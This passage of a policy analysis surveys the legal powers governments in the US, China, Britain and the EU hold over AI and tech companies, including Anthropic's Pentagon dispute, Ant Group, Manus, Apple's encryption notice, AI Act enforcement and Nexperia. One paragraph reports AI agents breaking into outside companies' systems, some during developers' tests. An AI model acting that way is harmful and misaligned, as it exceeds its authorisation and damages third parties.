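An equal protection claim adds little to a company's case. Congress may treat one company differently for any rational reason, unless the law also burdens a fundamental right such as free speech.

**Takings Clause.** Larkspur might have to sell the business for less than it is worth, because few buyers could afford it and antitrust law might rule out Larkspur's largest rivals. If the business was worth $500 billion in an ordinary sale and brought $350 billion in a rushed one, Larkspur could claim the missing $150 billion. The government would argue that Larkspur loses nothing because it keeps the sale price. Larkspur could cite a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court treated Hawaii's forced sales of land to tenants as takings that required compensation. Even a good claim would probably get Larkspur only money, long after the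 sale.

### Writing the law without a name

Drafters can reduce these risks by describing a company instead of naming it. A law might cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or earns more than a set amount. It can also refer to a list that officials keep. An early version of the BIOSECURE Act, a bill on biotechnology suppliers, named several Chinese companies, but the version Congress passed in December 2025 relied partly on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

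Even if a law uses a threshold to define which companies it covers, judges can ask whether the description fits only one. The law is more likely to survive if companies can enter or leave the group. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied student aid to men who had not registered for the draft, partly because they could still register. A law covering developers "that refused a Pentagon contract before March 1, 2026" would be suspect because Anthropic could do nothing to escape it.

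A law can target particular organizations without naming them. In 2025 Congress cut off Medicaid money for a year to abortion providers that met several conditions, including having received more than $800,000 from the program in 2023. The conditions covered Planned Parenthood's larger affiliates and very few other providers. A trial judge blocked the law, partly because she found it was probably a bill of attainder, but an appeals court lifted her orders that December.

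The other case began when Disney criticized a Florida law on classroom discussion of sexuality. The state then took away Disney's control of the local government around its theme park. Disney sued, claiming retaliation, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that a company generally cannot challenge an otherwise valid law by pointing to lawmakers' motives. Disney appealed but later settled. An AI company could therefore find retaliation easier to prove against a cabinet secretary than against Congress.

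### Bills on AI suppliers

Congress already names AI companies in its purchasing laws. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, restricts the use of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, in work for defense and intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Freshfields, it also covers AI companies based in China or certain other countries, or under those countries' unresolved influence.

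The same act gives suppliers a small protection. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the act's intelligence provisions authorizes officials to direct a vendor to "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". The clause does not stop officials from relying on another law.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further, making developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release or pay at least $1 million a day. Representative Sam Liccardo, by contrast, proposed barring agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. He offered this as an amendment to the Defense Production Act in response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.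 One objection was that Congress had not yet worked out its general approach to AI.

The main vehicle in late 2026 is the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which has separate House and Senate versions. Field (2026) compared them in July in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

| Subject | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banning AI products | Lets the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems | Consolidates existing purchasing bans on certain countries |
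| Buying AI | Calls for a framework to deploy AI quickly | Requires competition for AI models and cloud services, and protection against dependence on one vendor |
| Rights in software and technical data | Gives the government broad rights by default, unless shown otherwise | Similar, but only for noncommercial products and services |
| Military use of AI | Orders a review of policies on autonomous weapons and AI targeting | Requires human oversight and responsible development |
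| Contractors' finances | Limits the Pentagon's power to withhold progress payments | Restricts share buybacks and dividends, with possible loss of future contracts |

The rule on software rights could matter most to an AI developer. If model weights count as software, the House version might let the government claim a right to use and share weights delivered under a contract, while the Senate version would exempt an ordinary commercial model. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling only access to the model.

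The Senate committee also wants to supervise the Pentagon's purchases of company shares by creating an oversight board and requiring briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI. If developers agree to slow down together, such an exemption might protect them from suits like the one their subscribers filed.

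The House passed its bill by only 216–212 on July 22. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also tied the bill to stricter voter ID rules, which had stalled in the Senate. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee draft.

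The bill was still unfinished at the end of November. Negotiators usually merge the two versions in private, so any of these provisions could change or disappear. If they don't reach a deal, both versions will expire with the session.

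## Powers used in China, Britain and the European Union

Two American courts heard ByteDance's arguments against the TikTok ban before it took effect, though the company lost. Companies in China rarely get such a hearing. Britain and the European Union have independent courts, but officials there can act long before a judge rules.

| Action | How fast it worked | Could a court stop it? |
|---|---|---|
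| China halts Ant Group's share sale, 2020 | One day after regulators summoned its leaders | Not in practice |
| China reverses Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 | About four months from deal to order, and more than seven to the split | No, the law makes the decision final |
| Britain orders Apple to keep access to customers' data, 2025 | Apple withdrew its strongest encryption within weeks | Yes, but a hearing on the notice's legality is due only in 2027 |
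| The EU demands information from AI developers, 2026 | First demands three weeks after the powers began | Yes |
| A Dutch minister restricts the chipmaker Nexperia, 2025 | At once, for 50 days | Yes, but a court imposed stronger measures of its own |

### Ant Group's halted listing

Ant Group, a Chinese payments and lending company controlled by the billionaire Jack Ma, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing. On October 24, Ma gave a speech accusing China's banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and its regulators of stifling innovation. Four regulators summoned him and two Ant executives on November 2. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant halted the Hong Kong sale too.

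Officials said they were protecting investors and limiting financial risk. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of such joint loans. The concern was reasonable, but regulators had approved the listing only weeks earlier, so the speech probably affected the timing. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping made the decision himself.

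The penalties continued for almost three years. In April 2021, the antitrust regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and financial regulators told Ant to restructure. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan for breaking rules on consumer protection, payments and money laundering.

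Each step had some basis in law. The exchange could suspend a listing, and Chinese companies may sue agencies over fines. But no company can sue over a decision by Communist Party leaders, and the courts answer to the party. In 2017, China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal. Ant and Alibaba accepted their penalties.

### Controls on Chinese AI developers

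Chinese officials can also keep a model off the market. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The model's answers must reflect "core socialist values". Under official guidance, developers should test a model on thousands of questions and make sure it refuses at least 95 percent of a set it is not supposed to answer. The agency had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

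The government says these rules protect national security and citizens' rights while helping the industry develop. They amount to the kind of licensing that Trump's 2026 order on frontier models disclaims. They do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

Other Chinese laws give the state access to information. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies collect data, and to get permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court. Neither law mentions model weights, but the wording is broad enough to cover them, and no independent judge has to approve a demand. Chinese officials say the intelligence law also protects individual rights and does not require companies to break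 foreign laws.

The Communist Party also has influence outside these statutes. The Cyberspace Administration is both a government agency and a party office. Private companies must allow party branches. State funds own 1 percent stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these stakes carry special rights, such as a board seat at the ByteDance unit. An executive who gets a suggestion from the party has no written order to challenge, and knows that the same officials decide whether the company's next model can launch.

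Chinese law lets officials stop a citizen from leaving the country if the trip might harm national security, but officials have also relied on advice to limit travel. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports.

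### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, tried to move beyond the Chinese government's control. After an American investor led a $75 million funding round in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

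Chinese officials opened a review within weeks. The Commerce Ministry said companies must follow Chinese law when they export technology or sell themselves to foreigners. During the review, officials reportedly barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase on national security grounds and told the parties to undo it. It gave no detailed public explanation, though China Money Network describes a wider effort to keep American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

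Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June 12, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would return to independent operation and delete data that users had created since the sale.

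Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final, so Meta could not have appealed to a Chinese court. A Singaporean or American court might have refused to enforce the order, but that would not have helped founders who could not leave China.

### Britain's notice to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British ministers can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data when officials have a warrant. The required capabilities can include removing encryption the company itself applied. The minister must consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve it. The company must not reveal the notice without permission.

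In early 2025, Apple received a technical capability notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices so that Apple cannot read their files. That February, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a way around it. It then brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the organisation and three other claimants, including the civil liberties group Liberty, filed their own complaint in March 2025.

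The British government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

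On November 19, 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Ministers had argued that confirmation would harm national security. The judges found that the government had already departed from its policy of silence by letting Apple brief American officials and, they inferred, by authorizing press briefings (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

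The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home or car and that online data should be no different. A spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said that elected governments and judges should make these decisions, rather than people "in the boardrooms of technology companies". Privacy campaigners answer that a system that can decrypt one customer's files puts other customers at risk, whereas searching one home does not make other homes less secure.

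A notice could probably require an AI company to keep customers' chats readable, because the act's definition of a telecommunications service covers many online services that store messages. It could not make the company drop its limits on military use. A separate power, the national security notice, comes closer to that because it can require a telecommunications operator to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. Whether that includes supplying an AI model is untested, and if ministers tried to use the power this way, the public might not find out for years.

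### Britain's emergency powers

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers go much further in an emergency, by making regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, or that order people to do particular things. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or banks could qualify.

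Under Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that take effect immediately, but only if the need is urgent and existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Judges can strike them down for breaching human rights. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI company's refusal to sign a contract would not qualify as an emergency. If a model were attacking British networks, ministers could try to shut down the servers running it in Britain, but they could not seize servers abroad.

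### What the EU can demand under the AI Act

The EU's main power over AI developers applies in ordinary times. The European Commission gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

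In the official text on the Commission's website, the powers increase in severity:

1. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to source code and appoint outside experts.
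3. Under *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to follow the rules, reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it.

These requests are compulsory in practice because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond before it imposes a fine.

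The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company could also ask EU judges to annul a withdrawal order, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk. The act does not state this requirement for withdrawal, the harsher measure, but a court would probably still require the Commission to show that withdrawal was proportionate.

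The EU's AI Office sent its first formal demands for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the demands went to dozens of companies after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

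*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month. Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty may be that the act mainly regulates models on the European market, while some of the break-ins happened during developers' own tests. The Commission also has limited resources, with only 36 staff in its model evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

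### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

A national government in the EU can act faster than the Commission. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers buy by the billion. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure supplies in an emergency. His order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or staff, or making certain other decisions, without his approval, but it let production continue. He said serious management failures threatened Europe's access to the chips.

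Nexperia's European managers separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to remove Zhang Xuezheng as chief executive. They accused him of making Nexperia order more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned. The court suspended him within a day. A week later, it put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent trustee and appointed a director with a deciding vote. Court records showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to avoid US trade restrictions. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

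China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish about 70 percent of its chips. It accused the Dutch of improperly interfering in a company's affairs. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing civilian exports again in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19.

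The court's measures lasted much longer. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept them in place and ordered a full investigation. Nexperia's European side had stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese plants, and Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

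Wingtech then sought 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia and others in Chinese courts (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026), and a court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop some of those claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that officials the Dutch court had appointed were meanwhile asking investors about buying a stake in Nexperia.

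A government that tried to control an AI company through its directors could end up in a similar position, with each country's courts backing different managers. It would also have to consider which parts of the business were in other countries.

### Whether Anthropic's dispute could arise in Europe

A dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon could also arise in Europe. The AI Act makes developers reduce dangerous risks and gives officials no power to demand fewer safeguards, but it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Those remain a matter for national governments, which can refuse a supplier's usage limits as the Pentagon did.

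Britain and EU governments can also punish a supplier by excluding it from contracts. The EU's 2009 directive on defense purchasing lets governments exclude a company, even on secret evidence, if it lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State". Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a company on a public debarment list as a threat to national security. An official could argue, as the Pentagon did, that a supplier whose model might refuse an order is unreliable.

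France has an even broader power to compel supply. Under its Defense Code, as amended in 2023, the cabinet can requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a threat to the country's essential activities, population or territory, whereas the US Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts. If Mistral, a French AI developer that works with the armed forces, refused a military use during a crisis, the government could try to requisition both its models and its engineers. Mistral could ask France's highest administrative court for an urgent ruling, but judges might hesitate to overrule ministers in a crisis.

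A similar dispute could therefore arise in Europe, though copying Hegseth's boycott would be difficult. Excluding a supplier in Europe normally bars it only from public contracts, and the supplier can challenge the exclusion in court. A minister who told private companies to stop dealing with the supplier would need another legal basis, and EU judges would ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

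### Courts, mobility and dependence on American suppliers

China's powers are the most frightening to companies because judges are unlikely to block their use. But this gives founders a reason to leave early, as Manus tried to do, so officials have to control people and technology as well as companies. Investors may also prefer startups with no ties to China. Independent courts slow a government down but can also make its actions last longer. Karremans suspended his order after 50 days, under pressure from Beijing, while the measures imposed by Dutch judges were still in force a year later.

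An American company can also respond to a European order by withdrawing its product. Apple did this in Britain, and Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. If the Commission ordered a leading AI model off the market, European businesses would lose it while their American competitors kept using it. Fines and information demands therefore give the Commission more leverage than a ban, unless the model is dangerous enough for Europeans to accept the loss.

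Washington can apply pressure too. In July 2025, while Britain was pressing Apple, the Financial Times quoted a British official saying the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". The danger was more direct in June 2026, when an American export order cut European customers off from Anthropic's newest models overnight. A European government that seized a local data center might get a copy of an American model, but it would still depend on the United States for the next version. It has much more power over a domestic developer such as Mistral, though it would also lose more if that developer moved abroad.
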